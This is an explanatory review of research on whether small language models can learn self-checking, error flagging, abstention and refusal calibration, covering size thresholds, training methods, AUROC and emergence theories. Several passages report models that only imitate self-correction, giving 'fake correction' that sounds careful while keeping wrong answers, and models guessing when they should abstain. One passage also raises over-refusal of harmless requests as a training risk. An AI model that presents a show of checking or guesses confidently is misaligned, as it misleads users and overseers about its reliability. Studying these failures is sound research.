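# Model size and the ability to learn self-checking and safety behaviour

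## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Large language models are neural networks that produce text. Developers first train them to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then to follow instructions and answer questions. Developers now also want a model to assess its own answer and revise it if needed (self-critique), mark a step that looks wrong (error flagging), decline to answer when it does not know (abstention), and refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar (refusal calibration). An auxiliary objective is any such behaviour that developers train in addition to the main task. Several studies have found that small models fail to learn these behaviours, or lose ability while learning them, whereas larger models learn them with little loss of ability.

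*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) describes one such failure in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. After training on examples of careful self-checking, the model responded to corrections with phrases like "let me reconsider" but usually got the answer wrong again. It corrected a wrong first answer 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before the training.

The general claim is that there is a capability threshold, a level of ability below which a given training method fails to produce a given behaviour. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) argues that any trend with size is specific to a combination of risk, method and evaluation. The same applies to thresholds. In full, the claim is that behaviour B, trained by method M into models of family F, appears reliably and with few resources above some level of ability, and below that level either fails to appear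 or takes too many resources. With a different method, the threshold may move or vanish. "Small models cannot learn to check themselves" is a much bolder claim, and nobody could establish it without trying every method.

The claim is also stronger than "larger models do better", which is true on most measures, because it involves a size threshold. If self-checking improves smoothly with size, a small model can still learn a weaker version of it. Below a threshold, trying to teach it would either have no effect or produce a model that sounds careful but is right no more often.

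### Three ways to fail

The simplest failure is inability, where the trained model flags no more errors and declines no more unanswerable questions than before. Another is imitation, where the model picks up the wording of the behaviour without its function, as Sadasivan's did. The third is ability loss, where the model gets worse at something it could already do, whether or not it learns the new behaviour. Sadasivan's attempt on a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model cut its score on a coding test from 83.5% to 67.7%. When the training is for safety or helpfulness, researchers call the lost ability an alignment tax.

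A model that only imitates self-correction will also try to correct itself more often, so an experimenter has to measure separately how often the model tries and how often the attempt helps. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured both in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. They pushed the model's internal activity towards an unrelated topic while it answered a question, and counted how often it broke off and started again. They then trained it on synthetic answers that begin off topic and recover with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right". The more of these examples the training mix contained, the more often the model restarted, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. That may be because the disturbance continued after each restart and limited how good a second attempt could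 be. McKenzie and colleagues stress that they tried only one training recipe.

Their model was well above the smallest sizes, and larger models also imitate checking. *FoE* (2026), a study of reasoning errors, uses the label "fake correction" for cases where Alibaba's Qwen3-8B edited its text but kept the wrong logic. It found these mostly in the model's later attempts at a problem. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), large reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, mostly repeated their earlier reasoning when they checked a finished answer. So when a small model only imitates checking, that is not by itself evidence that its size is the cause.

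### Size and capability

Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer builds in a similar way. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), for instance, came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which differed in the number and width of their layers (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). "Small" has no official definition. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) drew the line at 3 billion (3B) in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. A workable division counts models of 3B or under as small (including the largest GPT-2), those of 4B to 14B as mid-sized, and those above 14B as large.

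Parameter count is only a rough measure of ability, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated that the best open models doubled their capability per parameter about every 3.3 months. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3B model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo that scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. This matches DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671B parameters, but the 3B model still trails larger ones on tests that rely on knowledge.

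That split between reasoning and knowledge seems to be general. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested open models on obscure facts and found that the number of facts a model of a given size can recall has not grown measurably over time, even though reasoning ability per parameter has. Size thresholds therefore probably differ between behaviours. Checking a proof draws mostly on reasoning, so its threshold could fall as training recipes improve. The threshold for a behaviour that depends on broad factual knowledge is likely to fall less.

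Model size also depends on which parameters are counted. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each piece of text. In Li's quiz, these models' total parameter count explained 67% of the variance in factual recall, while the active count explained 41%. The active count may matter more for reasoning, however, so a 30B mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary 30B model should not automatically be treated as the same size.

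### How developers train the extra behaviours

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows next-word prediction into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, or from scores based on those pairs, to produce the kind of answer that people (or another model standing in for them) prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, a program checks its attempts, for example by running the code or comparing the final number with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

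A small model that fails under one training method could well succeed under another, so the choice of method affects what a failure means. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the example's words, and it is much easier to write "let me reconsider" than to reconsider. Reinforcement learning rewards only the result. The methods also differ in how much of the network they need to change. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model of about 8B reached 91% on a set of school maths problems when reinforcement learning adjusted just 13 numbers, while supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance.

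Many of the experiments on small models save money with low-rank adapters, usually under the name LoRA. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small addition to them. If W is a weight matrix, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an adapter of rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers where W holds almost 16.8 million. In the experiments behind Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company of that name, adapters did as well as full training on datasets of the usual size, as long as they covered all of the network's layers. Adapters on the attention layers alone, the part of the network that carries information between positions in the text, did worse even with a matching number of trainable parameters.

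In distillation, a smaller student model trains on answers written by a larger teacher model. This is the usual way to get self-checking or refusals into a small model, but it adds another possible cause of failure, because the teacher may be a bad match for the student. Li and colleagues found that a 0.5B student averaged 20.4 on five maths tests after learning from a 3B teacher and only 16.9 after learning from a 72B one.

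### Measuring whether a model knows when it is wrong

Self-checking and abstention both need some signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Two common measures of this signal, calibration and AUROC, are easy to confuse. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it plainly as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

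Suppose a model answers five questions. Three answers are right, with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two are wrong, with confidences of 70% and 50%. That makes six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except the one that matches the right answer at 60% with the wrong one at 70%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The model is overconfident, because its average confidence is 70% but only 60% of its answers are right. Subtracting ten points from every confidence makes the average match the accuracy, but the AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order does not change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point with a model that inflates all its confidences equally.

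If a model assigns 60% confidence to each of five answers and three are correct, its calibration is perfect. But its AUROC is 0.5, because identical confidence scores can't distinguish the correct answers from the ones that need revision.

To pick out its own errors, a model mainly needs to assign higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. AUROC measures how well it does this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published AUROC values for factual questions, most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones.

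### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can predict when a threshold should exist, given some assumptions about how models learn, but experiments are needed to test whether real models satisfy those assumptions.

The experiments that need the fewest resources test existing models without further training. In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), models above 1.6B parameters did significantly better on a commonsense quiz than models below 1.5B, except in one family, OpenELM. Such results show what models can already do, but not what they could learn. For example, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a blind spot in which models fail to fix errors in their own output that they would fix in someone else's, and fine-tuning on examples of errors and corrections reduced it by 76%.

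Success in these tests can also be misleading. According to *The Calibration Floor* (2026), most of the apparent gain from self-correction in models up to 12B parameters came from fixing the format of answers so that the scoring program could read them, and very little came from better reasoning. A second attempt may also change little. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), code models of 1.5B to 7B parameters that saw their own earlier program often wrote nearly the same one again.

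Training a single model, or a few small ones, gets closer to the question. If the training works, the threshold for that recipe lies below the model's level of ability, but a failure shows only that one recipe failed. Sadasivan did not try rewards based on checkable outcomes and tested nothing above 2.3B, so those experiments don't show whether a larger model would have done better with the same training. Some of the runs also used attention-only adapters, which did poorly for Thinking Machines. That probably doesn't fully explain the results, since an adapter on all the layers left the 1.7B model with an even lower coding score, 62.8%.

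Chance differences between training runs are a further problem with the smallest models. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports training a Turkish model with 151 million parameters three times on the same recipe, with different random seeds, and getting helpfulness scores of 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2. The last fourteen versions of the model, across every recipe, scored between 75 and 82, so one run per recipe would have been almost useless for comparing recipes.

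Some tests use small models as monitors, which read another model's output and flag misbehaviour. These tests show whether a small model can catch another model's errors, but it might do that without being able to catch its own.

Only a size comparison, with the same recipe at several sizes, speaks directly to a threshold. Canale sets out what a good one needs:

- at least five sizes, spanning a factor of a hundred, with the same data and recipe throughout
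- base models, meaning models before any instruction or safety training, so that earlier treatment does not differ between sizes
- the removal of models too weak for the behaviour to mean anything (a 70-million-parameter model cannot meaningfully flatter its user)
- a target that also limits lost ability and refusals of harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refuses everything would count as safe

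Besides the overall trend, Canale also asks for the change between each pair of neighbouring model sizes, which would show a threshold if there is one.

Few studies meet this standard. Li and colleagues come fairly close in the number of model sizes they tested. They trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems, using either short solutions or long ones full of second thoughts and backtracking, and averaged the scores on five maths tests.

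| Student model | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

In both families, training on long solutions gives worse results than training on short ones up to 3B and better results from 7B or 8B. The pattern is unusually clear, but it still needs careful reading. The students were instruction-tuned models, not base models. The procedure also changes with size, with full training below 14B and adapters above, although the reversal falls among models that had full training. More importantly, the table shows the size at which long solutions become the better training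 data, not a size below which learning from them is impossible. When Li and colleagues trained the 3B Qwen model on a mixture of one long solution for every four short ones, it scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Long solutions also hurt a 1.5B mathematics model much less than the general 1.5B model. Both results suggest that the obstacle is a mismatch between the data and what the model has already learned, with parameter count as a proxy for it.

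Size comparisons can also fail to find a minimum size. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 4B and 8B each wrote several solutions to a set of problems, checked them, and trained on the ones that passed. All three improved in mathematics, science and coding. In science, the smallest model gained 4.4 points and the largest gained 2.7. Three sizes are too few to generalise from with confidence, and the scores measure how well the models solve problems, not how well they spot errors. But if there is a size below which Qwen3 models check their solutions too poorly to learn from this method, it is probably smaller than 0.6B.

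## Theoretical reasons to expect a threshold, and reasons to doubt one

Two arguments suggest that self-checking requires a minimum size or ability. The capacity argument is that a small network can store less, so it is unlikely to learn behaviours that training rarely rewards. The prerequisite argument is that a model cannot report an error it cannot detect. Both come from research in 2023 and 2024 on how language models improve in general, so applying them to safety training requires some extra assumptions.

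### Room in the network

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn in separate pieces, called quanta. A piece might be a single fact or a rule, such as how to continue a numbered list. A network either has a given piece or lacks it, and a well-trained network acquires the most useful pieces first. If every piece takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C of them. The kth most useful piece then needs a network of at least kC parameters, which amounts to a threshold.

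The theory also implies how fast the threshold rises for rarer skills. It assumes that the share of predictions that piece k helps with follows a power law:

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

The same α also determines how fast the average prediction error falls as networks grow. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. With that value, a skill that is useful a tenth as often is about 8.4 times further down the queue and needs a network about 8.4 times as large. People seldom publish text in which they make a mistake, notice it and correct it, so self-correction presumably comes late in the queue.

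The theory worked well in a toy experiment, in which Michaud and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 500 neurons on 500 small logic puzzles, some of which came up far more often than others. Each puzzle had a rough threshold in network size, below which networks failed and above which they succeeded, while the average error over all the puzzles fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models is weaker. As the Pythia models grew, the error on most words fell gradually over several sizes, and only some words showed a single sharp drop. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by supposing that most predictions draw on many pieces at once, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives similar pieces from a different starting point and suggests that networks learn them gradually and in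 parallel. In that case, a small network might have a poor version of self-checking instead of none.

All of this concerns pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word. Michaud and colleagues do not extend it to auxiliary objectives. Fine-tuning on examples of self-checking makes the behaviour common in the training data and so moves it earlier in the order in which the network learns skills. If the network has no spare capacity, it must give up something else to learn the behaviour. The capacity argument therefore predicts that small models can learn self-checking but lose other abilities, and that large models lose little.

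### Detecting an error before reporting it

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied self-improvement, in which a model writes many answers, judges them and then trains on the ones it judged to be good. This can only work if the judgements carry information. Their measure of that is the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

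Suppose a model gets a question right in 40 of 100 attempts, then approves 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It keeps 36 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so accuracy among the kept answers is 50%, up from 40%, and the gap is 10 points. If it approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however strict it was. Because a strong model has less room to improve, Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the distance to a perfect score. In the example, this relative gap is 10/60, or about 0.17.

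Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models of several families and had each model judge its own. On maths problems, when the models wrote out their reasons before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of pretraining compute. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every judging method. They conclude that small models cannot improve themselves.

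That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on how the model gives its verdict. In their comparison of judging methods, Qwen2-0.5B gained 3.39 points when they used the probability it assigned to the label "Correct" to choose among its answers, but at most 0.64 when it had to write out its reasons first. So the model had some information about which answers were wrong, and its difficulty was probably in reasoning its way to a verdict.

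Results on other tasks differ greatly. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B Qwen2 models solved about 2% or fewer, and keeping only the answers they approved changed their accuracy by no more than a tenth of a point. The 72B model solved 8.8%, and the same filtering added 17 points. This looks like a threshold somewhere between 7B and 72B. The result is surprising because checking a completed Sudoku only involves looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked maths in pretraining but few checked Sudokus.

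No threshold appeared on trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 13.9% at 1.5B to 41.5% at 72B, but the gap stayed below one point at every size. A model has either learned a fact or not, and rechecking its answer adds almost nothing.

### Where the two arguments differ

Both arguments predict that larger models learn self-checking more easily, so we can't use that finding to choose between them. They differ on what should help a small model. If the model lacks capacity, more examples of self-checking should make the behaviour appear, but weaken its other abilities somewhat. If it cannot detect its mistakes, more examples would mostly teach it to sound careful, and it would help more to teach it more about the subject first. The prerequisite argument also predicts that the threshold differs between tasks, and that some tasks have none.

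The two failures Sadasivan reports each fit a different argument. The 0.6B model, which only imitated self-correction, seems to have been unable to detect its own errors, and the 1.7B model, which lost coding ability, seems to have lacked spare capacity. But an unsuitable training recipe could have caused both failures. Li and colleagues suspect that small student models struggle to learn from strong teachers' solutions partly because they know too little about the subject, which supports the prerequisite argument.

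Detecting errors is necessary for self-correction but not sufficient. A model that notices many of its errors can still lower its score by revising its answers if it introduces more errors than it fixes.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

An emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger models have, often with a sudden jump in between. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has L steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts, then

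score ≈ p^L

Suppose the task has ten steps and four models of increasing size attempt it.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the first model to the last, accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter, but the chance of a perfect answer rises more than eightfold. On a small test set, the weakest model might get no answers right and appear to lack the ability. The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false, but its curves resemble the published ones.

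Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 models to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and with a larger test set even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also created a jump where nobody had reported one. Networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the score counted only images rebuilt with an error below a fixed limit.

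Scoring self-correction only by final answers can easily produce a false threshold. To correct a wrong answer, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and repair it. If it manages each step half the time, independently, it succeeds in one case in eight, and a test of final answers would show little of its partial ability. Measures that give credit for partial ability, such as AUROC, are less likely to produce a false threshold.

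Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility of real jumps, and later work found some that their explanation does not cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with smooth measures, such as the probability of the correct option. Performance still started to rise only once a model's prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several smooth measures at once, including vocabulary and word length, though these measures are only distantly related to self-checking.

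The argument also matters less to someone who has to use the model. If a task really fails when one step in ten is wrong, the model with 0.80 accuracy per step is useless for it and the one with 0.99 is not, so there is a practical threshold even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. But a developer who knows the skill is improving smoothly has more reason to keep training a small model.

### Random seeds

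Most studies train one model per size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained many, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, small networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into two groups, one that could do it and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. But the most common result jumped, and that is the result a researcher with one run per size would probably see.

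Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random values, and trained each copy on news text with 10% multiple-choice questions mixed in. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% that guessing would give. All the copies of the 1.5B model scored around that level or above. So did all the 0.5B copies once the share of questions exceeded 20%, so raising that share had the same effect as using a larger model. The split remained when they used a smooth measure, so it is not a scoring artefact. However, answering in the required format is a modest skill, and replacing two layers differs from training a model from scratch.

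These results are consistent with a true minimum size. Single-layer networks never solved the longer sums, however wide they were. But the minimum lay well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They examined Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each using a different random seed. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The smaller models learned to do this in some runs and never did in others, while the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned it in all ten. The skill appeared abruptly, when parts of the network called attention heads learned which earlier words to draw on. The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version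 of the model saved just before the skill appeared, and recovered most of the missing performance.

This counts against the simplest version of the capacity argument. If one 70-million-parameter network learns a skill and another with different starting values does not, the second had enough parameters but failed to find the solution. These studies did not test self-checking, which is much more complicated than repeating a sequence. But in any comparison with one run per size, a failure may not mean that the model was too small. If a small model succeeds in 30% of runs and a large one in 90%, there is a 63% chance that a single run of each will show the small one failing and the large one succeeding, even though both sizes can learn the behaviour.

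### Fine-tuning moves the threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, compared models that saw only a few examples in the prompt with the same models after fine-tuning on the task. They used partly trained versions of 3B, 7B and 13B models and measured each one's ability by L, its prediction error in pretraining, where lower is better. They described performance with a line that stays flat and then rises:

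performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E is the point of emergence, B is the score before it, and A is how steeply performance improves afterwards. On school maths problems and a broad multiple-choice exam, fine-tuning moved E towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. In some cases, Snell and colleagues could use this shift to predict when an ability would emerge without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Models of different sizes with the same L performed about equally well, even after fine-tuning, so performance depended on how well a model had learned to predict text.

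Models that have not been trained to check themselves therefore probably need to be larger to start doing so than models that have. How much larger is unknown, because Snell and colleagues tested ordinary tasks, not safety behaviours. Fine-tuning also moved the bend in the curve without removing it. In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, fine-tuning six models of at most 355 million parameters clearly improved their use of four of six rules of deduction. The two exceptions were proof by cases and proof by contradiction, which need longer chains of reasoning. A missing prerequisite could explain this pattern, but so could the small training set, which had 1,800 examples in total.

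### Whether small models know their limits more easily

Size might even be a disadvantage for abstention. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The post adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

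The calibration claim is weaker than it sounds, because *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the post, uses a very undemanding measure of calibration. It takes the statements to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compares the total probability the model gives them with their actual share of the training text. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability passes this test perfectly, even though its probabilities don't distinguish right statements from wrong ones.

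Their main theorem even supports the prerequisite argument. For a model that is calibrated in this sense, and for questions with far more wrong answers than right ones, it gives approximately

rate of false answers ≥ 2 × rate of error in telling valid statements from invalid ones

A network too simple to represent the difference between valid and invalid outputs must therefore produce errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. When a sentence about a man or a woman reaches "completely out of", the model has no basis for choosing between "his mind" and "her mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time. A model of any size can avoid making false statements by always answering "I don't know", but it would be useless.

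The Māori example is easy because one decision covers a whole subject. Suppose a model would get 2 out of 100 questions right. If it declines them all, it makes the right choice 98 times without having to judge any particular question. If it would get 50 right, declining them all is the wrong choice 50 times, and it can only do better by working out which questions it would get right. Flagging an error in its own work is harder still, since it may have to find one bad step among nine good ones in a subject it only partly knows. Success at declining a whole subject is therefore no evidence that a model can do either of the harder tasks. Large models can fail even the easy case. DeepSeek-V3, with about 600B parameters, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday when told to answer only if it knew.

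The trivia results in *Mind the Gap* do not rule out abstention on factual questions, because the generation-verification gap compares different answers to the same question, whereas abstention depends on comparing different questions. A model could recognise that it does not know a person's birthday and still be unable to tell which of its 128 guesses is best.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a later and harder test. Judging one's own answers is hardest when about half of them are right, so the paper uses questions on which the models are close to that level. It also compares the models by AUROC, so good calibration alone is not enough. Qwen3-4B did about as well as leading models that were far more accurate. This is good evidence that judging its own answers takes a model less ability than getting them right, at least from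 4B upwards. It doesn't show whether the same is true at 1B or below.

A model may also fail to abstain because of how developers score it. Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, "I don't know" earns nothing and a guess might earn a point, so training towards such tests encourages models of every size to guess. OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The two models answered almost the same share correctly, so the difference in abstention is probably due more to training than to knowledge.

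## Tests of self-assessment across model sizes, without new training

The best-known size threshold for a safety behaviour is 22 billion parameters. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reported that Anthropic's models of about that size or larger could avoid biased or discriminatory answers when prompted to. The study compared eight model sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight models had already been trained as helpful assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the main comparison changed only the prompt.

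### A threshold that moved

Each question came in three forms: alone, with a request to avoid bias, and with that request plus a step where the model first wrote out how to avoid bias. One experiment used BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The answer is not in the text, so the correct response is "impossible to tell". Without the request, larger models gave more stereotyped answers. With the request and the written reasoning, the bias score of the 175B model fell by 84%.

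In another experiment, models filled in the pronoun in sentences about people's jobs, and Ganguli and colleagues compared their choices with the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation stayed near 0.5 when the prompt included no request about stereotypes or statistics. Large models could lower it to about 0 when asked to avoid stereotypes and raise it to nearly 1 when asked to match the statistics. In the last experiment, models decided whether to admit a student to a law-school course, and only the student's race changed. The 175B model favoured white students by 3 percentage points without the request, and Black students by 7 points with the request and the written reasoning.

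Ganguli and colleagues attribute the result to two abilities that they believe models acquire at around 22B parameters: following instructions, and understanding complex ideas of harm such as stereotyping and discrimination. This is a version of the prerequisite argument. The request comes before the model answers, so this kind of self-correction doesn't require a first answer to correct, and the experiments measure instruction following more than self-critique. On BBQ, the smaller models also showed less bias before the request was added, so it had less bias to remove, which may have made the threshold look sharper.

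*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reported a lower size threshold. It repeated the pronoun test and part of BBQ on seven open models of 355 million to 70 billion parameters. Asking the models to avoid bias improved the results of every model from 3.8B upwards. The 3.8B model, Microsoft's Phi-3, had been through safety fine-tuning, and on BBQ it beat all three Llama-2 models, including the 70B one, with and without the request. A 1B model sometimes got worse, and two GPT-2 models could not answer in the required format.

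The smaller models were still weaker at understanding social norms. They improved further when the request spelled out which stereotypes to avoid, whereas the 70B model had little room to improve. Only the 70B model did better on every task when it wrote out its reasoning first. When the request told the models to use "they", every model from 3.8B upwards got a perfect score. None of the models consistently refused a request to give biased answers.

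Liu and colleagues conclude that the threshold is 3.8B, but like the earlier figure of 22B, it is not fixed. They tested nothing between 1B and 3.8B, and the models on either side of that gap differ in much more than size. GPT-2, for example, dates from 2019 and had no instruction training. Testing whether size was the obstacle would require applying Phi-3's training to a 1B model. The two studies identify the smallest size at which particular training recipes produced the behaviour, and better training reduced that size almost sixfold. There may still be a minimum size, because a model has to be able to follow simple instructions before it can follow one about bias.

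Success on these tests may not require much self-assessment either. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, asked three models of 7B to 8B parameters to revise their answers over several rounds. In Mistral-7B, requests to avoid stereotypes raised the share of unbiased answers about age from 59% to 87%. The models could also make toxic text less toxic, but they succeeded at this more often than they correctly picked the less toxic of two of their own responses. Picking is a hard test, because two responses chosen at random can be almost equally toxic, but the result suggests that a model can produce a better answer on request without recognising that it is better.

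### Judging whether an answer is right

Tests that ask models to judge their own answers come closer to self-assessment. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then saw its answer with the options "True" and "False". Its confidence was the probability it gave to "True". Larger models judged their own answers better on almost all tasks. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short.

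Comparing model sizes is complicated because each model judged its own answers. Small models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge, so self-assessment improved with size even though larger models had the harder task. On programming tasks, small models' answers were nearly always wrong, so a small model could score well by rating every answer as unlikely to be correct.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the 52B model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 to 0.69 on story completion, programming and school maths problems. Larger models generally transferred the skill to new tasks better.

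In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to fault. But the paper notes that the training data contained more critiques of large models' answers, and says there was no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, found something more like a threshold in model size. They asked several families of models to judge answers, including wrong ones chosen to be convincing. On maths problems and questions that invite common misconceptions, all the medium-sized and smaller models did about as well as guessing. Among the models without instruction training, only the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 did clearly better, and even that model was right only 54% of the time on programming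 tasks. Luo and colleagues counted only verdicts that followed written reasoning, which may have hidden some ability in the smaller models, as it did for the 0.5B model in *Mind the Gap*.

When PaLM 2 models judged their own answers, larger models did better on maths, but all sizes were close to guessing on the misconception questions. Luo and colleagues suggest that checking can reveal a calculation slip but not a falsehood the model has learned, because the model will repeat the same error when it checks. The trivia results in *Mind the Gap* fit this explanation.

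Self-assessment is less closely related to size in more recent models, at least from 3B upwards. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested five models, from Ministral 3B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose size is not public. The table shows the results for Ministral 3B and GPT-4.1 when each gave one answer and then judged it, using the same true-or-false method as Kadavath and colleagues.

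| Questions | GPT-4.1 accuracy | Ministral 3B accuracy | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Ministral 3B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 65% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Broad academic exam | 56% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Medical entrance exam | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 is far more accurate than Ministral on all three sets, but it is better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones only on the misconception questions. The pattern is the same when each model is scored with its best of nine methods, and Ministral then reaches 0.72 and 0.74 on the two exams.

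This is good evidence that a model does not need to be large to judge its own answers, but it does not show that the small model does so as well as larger ones. A weak model gets many questions wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and such errors may be easier to detect than a strong model's near misses. Ministral's confidence would also be less useful in practice. If only a fifth of its medical answers are right and its AUROC is about 0.7, many of its most confident answers will still be wrong.

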